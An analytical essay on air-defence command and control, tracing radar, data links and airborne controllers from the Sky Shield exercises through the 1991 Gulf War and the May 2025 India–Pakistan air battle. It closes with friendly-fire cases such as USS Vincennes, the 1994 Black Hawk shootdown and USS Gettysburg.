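NORAD ran three much larger exercises, called Sky Shield, in September 1960, October 1961 and September 1962. Each time, the United States and Canada grounded civilian aircraft across most of the continent. In the first exercise, 310 bombers attacked, and about 360 fighters flew 1,129 sorties against them and attempted interceptions on 730. In the second, eight British Vulcan bombers joined the attack. A fighter made a simulated kill on the first Vulcan near Labrador, and the other seven crossed eastern Canada unchallenged.

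Smithsonian magazine reports NORAD's private conclusions. Nearly half the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the flights detected, 40 per cent later evaded the tracking radars by changing altitude or the size or shape of their formation. SAGE tracked aircraft for less than a third of the distance they flew within radar coverage. Chaff disrupted SAGE so badly that operators had to return to tracking by hand, and they could not track the bombers clearly until the bombers were well past the point where they could have dropped their bombs. NORAD concluded that no more than a quarter of the bombers would have been intercepted.

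Most of the failure therefore happened before the intercept calculation. If the defenders lost track of low-flying bombers after detection as often as they lost the rest, they detected half of them and kept track of 60 per cent of those, or about 30 per cent overall. No steering system, human or automatic, could have guided fighters to many more than that. A shortage of fighters is a less likely explanation, at least in the first exercise, where fighters attempted more than two interceptions for every bomber.

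A quarter just meets Vandenberg's standard for a highly capable defence. But it is barely above the 20 per cent that the scientists had given the old defences in 1952, and not every interception leads to a kill. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that SAGE achieved nothing. The old system had done very badly against modern jamming too. NORAD's paper describes how American bombers with new jammers flew through it in late 1956 and early 1957, blotted out the radars completely and "virtually eliminated" interceptions under close ground control. Nobody flew the Sky Shield raids against human plotters, so there is no way to tell how much better or worse the plotters would have done.

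The exercises were also unrealistic, in some ways that helped the defence and others that helped the attackers. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, said that safety restrictions and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many results. Real explosions would have hurt the defence, probably a great deal. A surprise attack would have hurt it too, but the defenders knew the date of each exercise months ahead. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low and admitted that a real enemy would fly lower. However, the attackers were Americans who could learn exactly how the defences worked, and some flew lower than the rules allowed.

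The public heard none of this at the time. Kuter declined to give a score and said the aim had been to train people. The Defense Department would not acknowledge that it had measured the results in detail. About twenty-five years later, it ruled that NORAD, as a command of two nations, could refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of the findings became public only in 1997, and some are still secret. The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, an Air National Guard page, now says the defenders "intercepted and defeated" about 25 per cent of the bombers. This is more generous to the defenders than "no more than one-fourth", and it applies to a single exercise a figure that Smithsonian magazine gives for all of Sky Shield.

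The exercises went less well for the bombers than the figure suggests. Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that they exposed weaknesses in the tactics of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, which still flew its bombers in high-altitude formations, as in the Second World War. The command switched to single aircraft at low altitude and cancelled designs for new high-altitude bombers. So the defence could be dangerous to bombers that flew where its radars worked well, which fits the Deep River results.

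Jamming threatened the steering commands as well as the radars. NORAD judged that fighters under SAGE's data link were "somewhat better off" than those relying on voice radio, but still vulnerable. Directional antennas would have concentrated the signal on the fighter and made it harder to jam. The programme to buy them for about $23 million lost its funding in 1961, and NORAD then warned that it could not be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

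### Soviet ground control

The Soviet Union built its own automated systems for this. In one, Vozdukh-1M, a ground station calculated the interception and sent commands to the fighter over a data link called Lazur. According to a contributor to the flight-simulation forum thread *Lasur GCI* (2021), the link in Polish MiG-21s ran one way and showed the required course, height and speed on the cockpit instruments, and the pilot flew the aircraft to match. If that is right, the pilot had more to do by hand than an American in an F-106 whose autopilot followed commands from SAGE. The usual contrast between free American pilots and remote-controlled Soviet ones does not hold for air defence equipment, though it may hold for training and habits.

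Not all of the Soviet force worked this way. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61*, an American estimate from July 1961 published by the Office of the Historian, judged that poor voice radio severely limited much of the fighter force, and that the more modern units in the west were better off. A later US Air Force evaluation, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Uragan Soviet automatic air defense interception system*, called Soviet performance unimpressive by Western standards but said the system was easy to maintain, move and hide.

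Soviet commanders had a reason for tight control apart from any distrust of their pilots. Colonel General Ivan Pstygo, a senior air force officer, wanted fighters and ground-based missiles in one centrally controlled system because he was concerned that fighters would fly over their own side's missile batteries (Pstygo, 1975). A pilot who improvises there may be shot down by a friendly battery. Pstygo proposed waiting zones for the fighters above the missile areas, and command posts for both in the same place.

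The combat record supports the claim that ground control made Soviet-style pilots predictable more strongly than the claim that it left them helpless once they lost contact with their controllers. Western writers often make both claims.

On 30 July 1970, Israeli pilots drew Soviet-flown MiG-21s into an ambush near the Gulf of Suez and shot down five without losing an aircraft. The Soviet controllers had seen what looked like a small reconnaissance flight, while other Israeli fighters waited at low altitude where the radars could not detect them. As the Israelis expected, the controllers sent fighters to intercept the flight, and the Soviet pilots were as unaware of the hidden aircraft as their controllers. But the Israelis had far more combat experience and might have won without the ambush.

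North Vietnam's MiG pilots also relied heavily on controllers, mostly over voice radio, yet they outperformed the US Air Force's F-4s in June and July 1972. Close control did not make them ineffective while their controllers knew more about the air situation than the Americans did. Their radio traffic made them predictable, because Teaball's operators could overhear it. A data link would probably have revealed less, since it would have carried no conversation.

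There is less evidence that pilots were helpless without ground control. Syria's heavy losses in 1982, after Israel jammed its pilots' communications, are the standard example, but Israel also had better aircraft and missiles. The radio-silent MiG flights over North Vietnam suggest that pilots could carry out at least a planned attack without continuous orders. Warsaw Pact crews also had some room to adapt. *Automated Fighter Control in the Vozduh-1M System* (Palik, 2012), a Hungarian study based on manuals and interviews with former operators, examines how they changed the basic procedures in special tactical situations.

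A pilot who loses the support of the ground station also loses the wider air picture. The fighter's own radar covers only a cone of sky ahead of it, and in an early MiG-21 that cone was short. Better training can prepare the pilot to decide what to do next, but doesn't replace the missing information about where the other enemy aircraft are.

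## Airborne control and missile shots guided by data link

Ground radars cannot detect aircraft hidden by the curve of the earth, which is one reason low-flying bombers did so well in the Sky Shield exercises. CSBA, an American defence think tank, calculates that a radar antenna 10 metres high can detect an aircraft at 33,000 feet from up to 405 kilometres away, but one at 500 feet from only about 50 kilometres. At 250 metres a second, the low aircraft would reach the radar about three minutes and twenty seconds after it first appeared.

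A radar flying at 30,000 feet has a horizon about 390 kilometres away. It could in principle detect the same low aircraft from about 440 kilometres, giving the defenders nearly half an hour's warning, though the radar's power often sets a shorter limit. When the radar points down, the ground reflects far more of its energy than an aircraft does. Modern radars therefore measure how fast the source of each echo is approaching or receding and discard echoes that move like the ground. An aircraft flying straight across the beam approaches or recedes no faster than the ground beneath it, so the radar can discard its echo too.

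Airborne early warning aircraft carry controllers as well as a radar. The best known is the American E-3 Sentry, or AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System). Airman magazine's *Airframe* lists a mission crew of 13 to 19, compared with the hundred or more people in a SAGE centre. The controllers do much the same job as their predecessors on the ground, but they can take their radar to the battle, as Israeli crews did against Syria in 1982. But air forces own few of these aircraft. Air Combat Command's *E-3 Sentry* puts the number in American service at 16.

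### Firing on another aircraft's track

For decades, pilots needed their fighter's own radar to fire a radar-guided missile. Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, a paper for the US Air War College, describes the drawbacks of this with the Sparrow, the main American missile of this kind from Vietnam to 1991. The Sparrow homed on radar energy reflected from the target, so the pilot had to keep the fighter's nose pointed at the enemy until the missile hit. The beam also set off the target's radar warning receiver, which gave the enemy pilot time to evade.

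A data link and a missile with its own radar remove most of these problems. A radar aircraft far behind the fighter tracks the target and sends its position, course and speed over the link. The fighter pilot approaches with the radar off, so the enemy's warning receiver has nothing to detect. The fighter's computer works out where the missile and target could meet, and the pilot fires. The missile steers towards that point and receives radio corrections, called mid-course updates, as the target moves. Near the end it switches on a small radar in its nose, the seeker, and homes in on the target by itself. The enemy pilot may have no warning until then.

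The updates matter because long shots take time. A missile that averages 1 kilometre a second needs 200 seconds to fly 200 kilometres, and a target flying at 250 metres a second covers 50 kilometres in that time. If the target's pilot turns 30 degrees just after the launch, the target ends up about 26 kilometres from where the fighter's computer predicted. A seeker that can detect a fighter from 15 kilometres would not find the target from the predicted point.

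The track must also be accurate enough for the missile's seeker to take over. If the radar aircraft is 300 kilometres from the target, a bearing error of half a degree misplaces the target by 2.6 kilometres. A seeker that switches on 15 kilometres away and searches 10 degrees to each side covers about that distance on each side. If the error were one degree, the seeker would probably not find the target unless it searched a wider area. Errors in either aircraft's estimate of its own position add to the problem.

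Accounts of air battles often confuse three ways of sharing the work between the fighter and the radar aircraft:

| Arrangement | Fighter's radar | Source of the missile's updates |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted shot | On by the time of launch | The fighter, using its own radar |
| Silent shot | Off | The fighter, relaying the radar aircraft's track |
| Remote guidance | Off | The radar aircraft, directly |

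An assisted shot needs only a controller with a radio, while a silent shot needs a data link that carries accurate tracks. Remote guidance also needs a missile that can receive signals from the radar aircraft.

### The 1991 Gulf War

The US Air Force credits E-3 controllers with assisting in 38 of the coalition's 41 air-to-air victories in 1991, or 93 per cent. An older Air Force fact sheet on GulfLINK, a US Defense Department site, gives 38 of 40, and the enthusiasts' site dstorm.eu gives 39 of 41. "Assisted" could mean anything from steering a fighter throughout an interception to mentioning a distant contact once.

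The percentage is also weak evidence that the E-3s affected outcomes. They kept watch around the clock and, according to the fact sheet, provided surveillance and control for more than 120,000 coalition sorties. If nearly every fighter flew under their control, they would have "assisted" in nearly every victory even if their help made no difference. To measure their effect, analysts would need to compare these fighters with similar ones that fought without E-3s, and there were hardly any.

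In two cases, AWACS crews helped aircrews on ground-attack missions destroy aircraft they might never have found on their own. On 17 January, according to dstorm.eu's *Spojenecká vzdušná vítězství*, a pilot switched his radar from ground targets to air targets after an AWACS call and shot down an Iraqi F-7, a Chinese-built version of the MiG-21. In a more unusual case, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1991), an AWACS crew spotted an Iraqi helicopter and an F-15E crew destroyed it with a laser-guided bomb.

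The share of victories won beyond visual range is much less certain. Higby draws on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Air Force's official study. Pilots identified 24 of the 41 downed aircraft by eye, and another crashed before anyone had identified it. That leaves 16 possible victories beyond visual range, or 39 per cent. But the survey's wording is vague, and in some of these fights the long-range shot may have missed and a closer one brought the aircraft down. Higby is sure of only five, or 12 per cent, at distances between 16 and 30 kilometres.

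The five long-range kills Higby is sure of exceed the total from the four earlier wars he examines, in which American and Israeli pilots fired 61 radar-guided missiles from beyond visual range and scored four kills. He leaves out the Iran–Iraq war for lack of reliable data. CSBA includes it and credits Iranian F-14 crews with 62 victories using the long-range Phoenix missile, relying on books based on interviews with Iranian airmen. If even a tenth of those were genuine long-range kills, they would outnumber Higby's five.

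Pilots had often held back from long shots because they could not be sure whom they were shooting at. The rules in 1991 required confirmation that the target was hostile and that no friendly aircraft were in the area. The F-15C's radar could help with the first requirement by recognising some aircraft types from features such as the echo of their engine blades, and AWACS controllers could help with both. Higby writes that this combination gave commanders enough confidence to let F-15C pilots fire at targets they could not see. This is probably the best evidence for the command system in 1991, since it allowed shots that pilots would otherwise have had to pass up. The safeguard could still fail, as it did in 1994, when F-15 pilots under AWACS control shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq.

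The air picture was not enough to make missiles hit. E-3 AWACS aircraft served the whole coalition, but Air Force F-15Cs fired 67 Sparrows for 23 kills, while Navy and Marine fighters fired 21 for one kill. AWACS support alone cannot explain so large a gap. The two groups also differed in radar, training and missions, and several missiles may have been fired at the same target, so no single cause is obvious.

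Across all the American services, 27 per cent of Sparrow missiles scored a kill in 1991, compared with 11 per cent over Vietnam in 1971–73. The missile itself had improved, and CSBA points out that newer versions replaced vacuum tubes with more reliable solid-state electronics. The Iraqi pilots' failure to evade also contributed to the increase. Higby reports that they took no evasive action once a radar had locked on to them, because of poor training, faulty warning receivers or both. In January 1999, American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles at two Iraqi MiG-25s, all of which missed. One fight is weak evidence, but it suggests that the success of 1991 depended on more than the American equipment.

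The coalition also had far more aircraft. According to a US Air Force white paper published by PBS, that service alone flew over 65,000 sorties. *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, published by From Balloons to Drones, argues that Iraq had not designed its air defence network for an assault anywhere near that large.

These advantages tend to occur together. CSBA finds that most air victories since 1990 began beyond visual range, and that the winner almost always had longer-range sensors and missiles and usually had better support from controllers. RAND's Link 16 trial isolated the effect of the data link but not the effect of airborne control, because all the F-15s in the trial had airborne control.

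### Who lost what on 7 May 2025

Shortly after midnight on 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in response to a terrorist attack that killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs the air battle from interviews with Pakistani and Indian officials. The head of Pakistan's air force, Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Sidhu, sent up J-10Cs, Chinese-made fighters armed with the long-range PL-15 missile. He told his staff to target India's Rafales, its most modern French-made fighters. After the Indian strikes, he ordered his squadrons to switch from defence to attack. Experts estimate that about 110 aircraft fought for an hour, with both sides staying in their own airspace.

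India has admitted losing aircraft but has never said how many. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found evidence for up to four. It cites a *Washington Post* investigation that located three crash sites in India and identified wreckage at two of them as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. Video of an alleged fourth site circulated later. France's air chief said he had seen evidence of three losses, including a Rafale and a Russian-made Sukhoi. Two losses are therefore close to certain and a third is likely.

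Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian aircraft in the May 2025 conflict. Aaj News' *Serial numbers of Indian Rafale jets downed by Pakistan revealed* (2025) repeats a claim by the British magazine *Key Aero* that four Rafales were downed, and lists their serial numbers. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, describes photographs of debris in Indian-controlled territory that bears one of those numbers, BS 001. A serial number without wreckage is much weaker evidence. China's arms-industry regulator has said that J-10s shot down "multiple aircraft", according to Arab News' *China confirms J-10CE fighter scored first combat success in May India-Pakistan conflict*, but China sells the J-10 and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

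Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a fleet directory from the aviation publisher FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35. The drop may not reflect losses in the battle, because the edition that listed 35 came out in late 2025, months after the fighting. 观察者网's *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that the directory gives no reason for the change and relies on a database built from sightings, flight tracking and public documents. Indian officials dispute the figure and point to a June 2026 tender for the support of all 36 Rafales that India bought, though a support contract doesn't prove that all 36 still fly.

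Pakistan's losses are even less clear. According to Janes, India's air chief said in August 2025 that Indian surface-to-air missiles had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters and one large aircraft, which was hit at a range of 300 kilometres. Pakistan denies losing any aircraft in the air, but officials on both sides told Reuters that India hit a surveillance plane in a hangar on 10 May. Any exchange ratio for the battle would therefore depend mostly on whose claims were used to calculate it.

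There is also some doubt about what hit the Indian aircraft. American officials told Reuters that J-10s shot down at least one Rafale, and debris found in India confirms that Pakistan fired PL-15s. But some came down unexploded, so not all hit. The Stimson Center considers it possible that surface-to-air missiles or friendly fire caused some or all of the losses.

### What guided the Pakistani missiles

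Pakistani officials told Shah and Patel that a home-built network, Data Link 17, connected their Chinese fighters with a Swedish-made radar aircraft, the Saab 2000 Erieye. J-10s near the border could receive the Erieye's radar feed while it flew further back. Shah and Patel cite outside experts for the claim that this would have let the J-10s switch off their own radars and approach undetected. Pakistan's military did not respond when asked about that claim. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the network existed than that the J-10s used it to fire with their own radars off.

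Many later accounts also claimed that the Erieye itself guided the missiles. Quwa's *How the AWACS-Guided BVR Narrative Was Built*, an article by a Pakistani defence analyst, traces this story to its sources. On 12 May, a Chinese industry newspaper described in general terms a weapon that one platform launches and another guides. A week later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle* quoted Michael Dahm, a former US Navy intelligence officer, who suggested that a ground radar "may have" found the target, that a J-10C fired from long range, and that a radar aircraft sent updates to the missile. In June, The Diplomat's *The 100-hour War* added that Pakistan had "likely" switched to a Chinese data link called XS-3, and offered a "visualization" of how an ambush might have worked. Other writers then repeated these claims without the qualifications.

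Quwa found no Pakistani, Chinese or Western intelligence source who had confirmed that Pakistan operates XS-3 or anything comparable. It also quotes the journalist Alan Warnes, whose account is the only published one based on direct access to the Pakistan Air Force. A senior pilot told Warnes that the fighter's own radar locks on to the target and keeps "linking info to the missile until a certain range", when the missile's seeker takes over. In this kind of assisted shot, the Erieye would have supplied the air picture and assigned the targets, but the J-10C would have guided the missile.

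This is better evidence than any for the remote-guidance story, but it leaves some doubt. The pilot may have been describing normal procedure rather than the shots of 7 May, and an air force has good reason to hide its best methods. Warnes himself suggested that the J-10s may have kept their radars off.

Quwa also argues that remote guidance may have been unnecessary, since Pakistan claims to have fired from 160 to 190 kilometres and analysts generally put the J-10C radar's range at about 200. But a radar's range varies with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects, so a target that reflects a third as much as the one behind the 200-kilometre figure would be detected only at about 150 kilometres, closer than the claimed shots. The Rafale's designers tried to reduce its reflection, although missiles and fuel tanks under the wings increase it. Indian officials also told Reuters that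 the missile that hit the Rafale was fired from more than 200 kilometres away. If they are right, the J-10C probably needed tracking data from another source, at least at first.

The accounts by Reuters and by Warnes's pilot could both be true. A J-10C could have flown towards the border with its radar off, using the Erieye's tracks, and switched the radar on only to fire and guide the missile. The Indian pilot would then have had some warning, but only after the J-10C was in position. If so, the data link mainly helped the fighter get there unnoticed.

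### Range, surprise and orders

Indian officials gave Reuters a simpler explanation. They said faulty intelligence had led the Rafale pilots to believe that the PL-15 could reach only about 150 kilometres, so the pilots thought they were safe. A pilot who believes this has little reason to turn away at 180 kilometres, even with a perfect air picture.

The error may not have been as large as it sounds. The Aviationist points out that missile range depends on height, speed and the target's direction. Suppose a missile can fly 150 kilometres at an average of 1 kilometre a second. In those 150 seconds, a target approaching at 250 metres a second covers 37.5 kilometres, so the missile can hit it from 187.5 kilometres away at launch. If the target were flying away, the limit would be 112.5 kilometres. Published ranges often already assume an approaching target, and nobody outside the two air forces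 knows which way the Rafale was heading. Still, it is possible that India identified the missile correctly but misunderstood its range figure.

Surprise probably mattered too. Justin Bronk, an air warfare expert at RUSI, a British defence think tank, told Reuters that the Indians "were not expecting to be shot at". India had chosen to strike only what it called terrorist infrastructure, and may have expected Pakistan to respond with similar restraint. Its defence attaché in Jakarta blamed the losses entirely on political orders not to attack Pakistani military bases and air defences. Those orders left Pakistan's ground radars and missile batteries working, but they do not explain how a J-10C could hit a Rafale from so far away. The attaché also represents the armed forces, which had a motive to blame the politicians.

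Pakistani officials also say they jammed Indian sensors and communications. The Indian officials denied that the jamming blinded the Rafales but acknowledged that it appeared to have disrupted the Sukhois.

The following days offer a rough test of these explanations, because Pakistan still had its missiles and its data link. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said the air force corrected its tactics and flew again in large numbers on 7, 8 and 10 May. The Stimson Center found almost no visible damage to Indian forces from Pakistani attacks after the first night. If Chauhan is right, Pakistan's network achieved much less once Indian pilots knew the missile's range and expected an attack. But Pakistan claims that India grounded its fighters after the first losses. If so, the network may have kept protecting Pakistan without shooting anything down, much as Teaball may have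 done when North Vietnam grounded its MiGs.

The evidence does not show exactly how much each factor contributed. The misjudged range and the surprise explain why the Rafale pilots flew within reach of the PL-15. The data link helps explain how the J-10C pilots found them and got into position. Pakistan probably needed both, and a less well-connected air force with the same missile might have missed the chance. Dahm thought training and tactics mattered more than the fighters, and noted that India's mix of Western, Israeli, Russian and Indian equipment was much harder to connect.

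### What people decided

In both wars, machines mainly carried information and guided weapons. Computers turned radar echoes into tracks, and over Kashmir a data link sent those tracks to the fighters without voice communication. The PL-15's seeker homed by itself in the final seconds, but this was fire control because people had already chosen the target.

People still did most of the battle management. Sidhu decided to attack and to target Rafales. According to Quwa, the Erieye's role included assigning targets, which the controllers aboard normally do, and J-10C pilots fired the missiles. None of the accounts suggests that a computer selected a target or approved a shot. The battle therefore supports giving people better information sooner, as in RAND's trial, but provides almost no evidence about letting machines decide.

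However, a pilot who fires on another aircraft's track with the radar off, at a target 180 kilometres away in the dark, has no independent way to tell whether the target is an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner. An F-15C pilot in 1991, by contrast, could compare the controller's identification with what the fighter's own radar showed.

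## Telling friend from enemy

Pilots and missile crews identify a track by the label that a controller or computer has given it. American and allied forces share a standard set of labels. A new track starts as "pending", and then an operator or the system marks it unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. A "hostile" label is not an order to fire, but a crew that believes a missile is coming may have less than a minute to question the label.

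### How a track gets its identity

The quickest check is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator, usually located with the radar, sends a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies on a different frequency. Civil and military aircraft reply to the simplest signals with a four-digit code and their height. Western military aircraft also reply to encrypted signals. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that the codes change with time and that a modern fighter sends the signal automatically when its radar detects a target.

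A valid encrypted reply to an IFF interrogation is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or switched off, or the crew may have loaded the wrong code. The aircraft's own wing can block the antenna in a turn, and sometimes the interrogator is faulty. Airliners never answer encrypted interrogations because they don't carry the equipment. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the transponder on the British Tornado destroyed by a Patriot battery in 2003 failed to identify the aircraft as friendly.

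Aircraft on Link 16 also broadcast their position and identity. This gives a second way to recognize friendly aircraft, but it has the same weakness as the first, since a missing signal doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile.

The flight path is weaker evidence, but any radar track provides it. A ballistic missile falls much faster than an aircraft flies, but a cruise missile can look much like a low-flying fighter. Commanders can reserve certain routes and heights for friendly aircraft, but a damaged aircraft may leave them to take a short cut home. SAGE's computer compared every track with flight plans, but a flight that takes off late or changes mission may not match its plan.

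The radar echo may reveal an aircraft's type, as it did for F-15C pilots in 1991, and a passive receiver can identify the radar a target is using. Neither reveals who owns the aircraft. The United States and Kuwait both fly F/A-18s, and Iran bought its F-14s from the United States.

When other means of identifying an aircraft fail, a pilot can fly close enough to identify it by sight, which The Aviationist describes as standard procedure in Western air forces. Flying that close gives up the advantage of a long-range missile and exposes the pilot to attack. Pilots can also misidentify aircraft they see clearly.

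### How far to trust a "hostile" label

Even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the time when it labels a track hostile, if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The figures from the first thirty days of the 2003 Iraq war show how: 41,000 sorties, nearly all of them friendly, against nine ballistic missile attacks, which can be treated here as nine missiles. Suppose the defenders correctly label all nine missiles hostile and wrongly label one friendly sortie in every 1,000. (This error rate is illustrative, not a measurement.) They then have 41 false labels and 9 true ones:

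9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

The system correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties, yet only 18 per cent of its hostile labels are right. For half of those labels to be right, it could misidentify no more than one friendly sortie in about 4,600, and for 90 per cent, no more than one in all 41,000.

A simple rule could easily produce an error rate of one in 1,000. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the transponder check fails on 2 per cent of friendly sorties. That gives 820 silent friendly sorties and nine silent missiles, so only about 1 per cent of the objects that fail to reply are hostile. Now suppose the rule labels a silent object hostile only if it is heading for the defended site, and that one in twenty silent friendly aircraft is heading there. The rule would then mislabel 41 friendly aircraft, the same number as before. But if the site is an airbase or an aircraft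 carrier, perhaps half the silent friendly aircraft are heading there to land. The rule would then produce 410 false labels, and only about 2 per cent of its hostile labels would be right.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first, but it adds nothing if both depend on the same faulty transponder. If the second check catches nine in ten of the original 41 false labels and rejects none of the true ones, about four false labels remain, and 69 per cent of the hostile labels are right.

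The 18 per cent is not an estimate of how Patriot performed. Many of the 41,000 sorties never came near a battery, some types of aircraft are much easier to confuse with a missile than others, and most labels don't lead to a shot.

The proportion of enemies can also change within minutes. If twenty cruise missiles and twenty friendly jets are in the air, a system with an error rate of one in 1,000 will rarely mislabel any of them, and a crew can reasonably trust a "hostile" label. Half an hour later, the missiles are gone and only the jets remain, flying home. Any "hostile" label is now false, but it looks the same on the screen, and a crew that has spent the evening under attack may still trust it.

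### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically and directed the ship's missiles. Aegis also recorded its data, so the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the system's measurements with the crew's reports.

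The recordings showed the Airbus climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and answering IFF with a civil code. Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up. They also reported a military code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The investigators had a plausible explanation for the wrong code. An operator had pointed the IFF interrogator at the Airbus when it was near Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The interrogator's window probably stayed there while the Airbus flew on, and so picked up a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

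The altitude error is harder to explain. The investigation concluded that the crew, under stress, had fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had heard warnings about F-14s. Later analysts suggested that a reused track number caused the error. Aegis had changed the Airbus's track number after another ship reported the same aircraft, and the old number then went to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have been given the American aircraft's altitude instead of the Airbus's.

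The display made either mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The flight had also left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to a timetable.

More automation could well have prevented this error. A computer that compared successive altitudes would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, and even an arrow next to the track might have been enough. This supports automating the reading of data, but only partly supports automating the decision to fire. An automatic system would still have had to classify an aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, had not answered radio warnings and was flying towards a ship in combat. The civil code wouldn't have settled the question, since a fighter can transmit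 one too. Whether the system fired would have depended on how its designers had weighed such facts years earlier.

People could also get it right. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, judged that the aircraft was no threat.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people aboard died. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Mi-24 Hinds, Soviet-built gunships that Iraq flew. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* notes that they made this mistake after both an identification friend or foe (IFF) check and a visual check.

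The helicopters were using an IFF code that was correct outside the zone but wrong inside it, because nobody had made sure the Army crews knew about the change. The F-15s also sent the encrypted question. The lead pilot briefly got a friendly reply, then nothing, and investigators never established why.

The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters. He saw them only briefly, from above and at high speed. They carried large external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. He called them Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two aircraft, which the leader took as confirmation of the type.

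An AWACS crew was controlling the fighters. Its controllers had earlier spoken to the helicopters and marked them as friendly, but the helicopters dropped off radar among the mountains, and the friendly symbols later disappeared from the screens. When the F-15 pilots reported a contact, nobody aboard the AWACS warned them that it might be the Black Hawks. According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), GAO's later review of the Air Force's investigation found a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification.

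On paper, the helicopters had four protections: IFF, the visual pass, the wingman and the AWACS crew. These were not independent. The F-15 pilots believed they were the first friendly aircraft in the area that morning, which affected how they interpreted the lack of an IFF response, the helicopters' shape and the wingman's reply. If the protections had been independent and each had failed one time in twenty, all four would have failed together once in 160,000 encounters.

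Automating the identification would probably have repeated the error. A computer that combined a failed IFF check, a slow target at low altitude and the absence of any helicopter from the fighters' flight schedule would have reached the same conclusion as the pilots. The AWACS computer had earlier held the correct identification, and software that kept the last known position of every friendly aircraft could have prevented the error by warning the controllers when fighters headed for one. But a friendly symbol that stays on the screen too long could protect an enemy who flies into the same valley.

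### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

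U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary of the investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to people. It lists too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not speak up firmly enough to correct one another. The cruiser was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

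The full investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length, also describes many technical faults. The cruiser's IFF display sometimes showed old replies or omitted encrypted ones, and replies did not always match the ships' shared tracks. Link 16 had repeatedly dropped out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports an outage of about three hours that evening, which ended more than two hours before the shots. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

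These gaps may have mattered as much as the IFF fault. A crew that has tracked a jet for 200 kilometres has good reason to think it is a jet, but a jet that suddenly appears close to the ship looks more like a cruise missile that has just come over the horizon.

The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They therefore took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it actually reflected a fault in the ship's own equipment. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown aircraft flying towards the ships would almost certainly be an enemy. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that same night.

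The investigation found that the crew should still have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points". Speed was probably one of them, since a jet preparing to land normally flies much more slowly than an anti-ship cruise missile. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness", that the team could not help him regain awareness, and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

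According to Air Force Times, the strike group's staff first learned of trouble from its lawyer, who noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second, but the delay left the third jet in danger.

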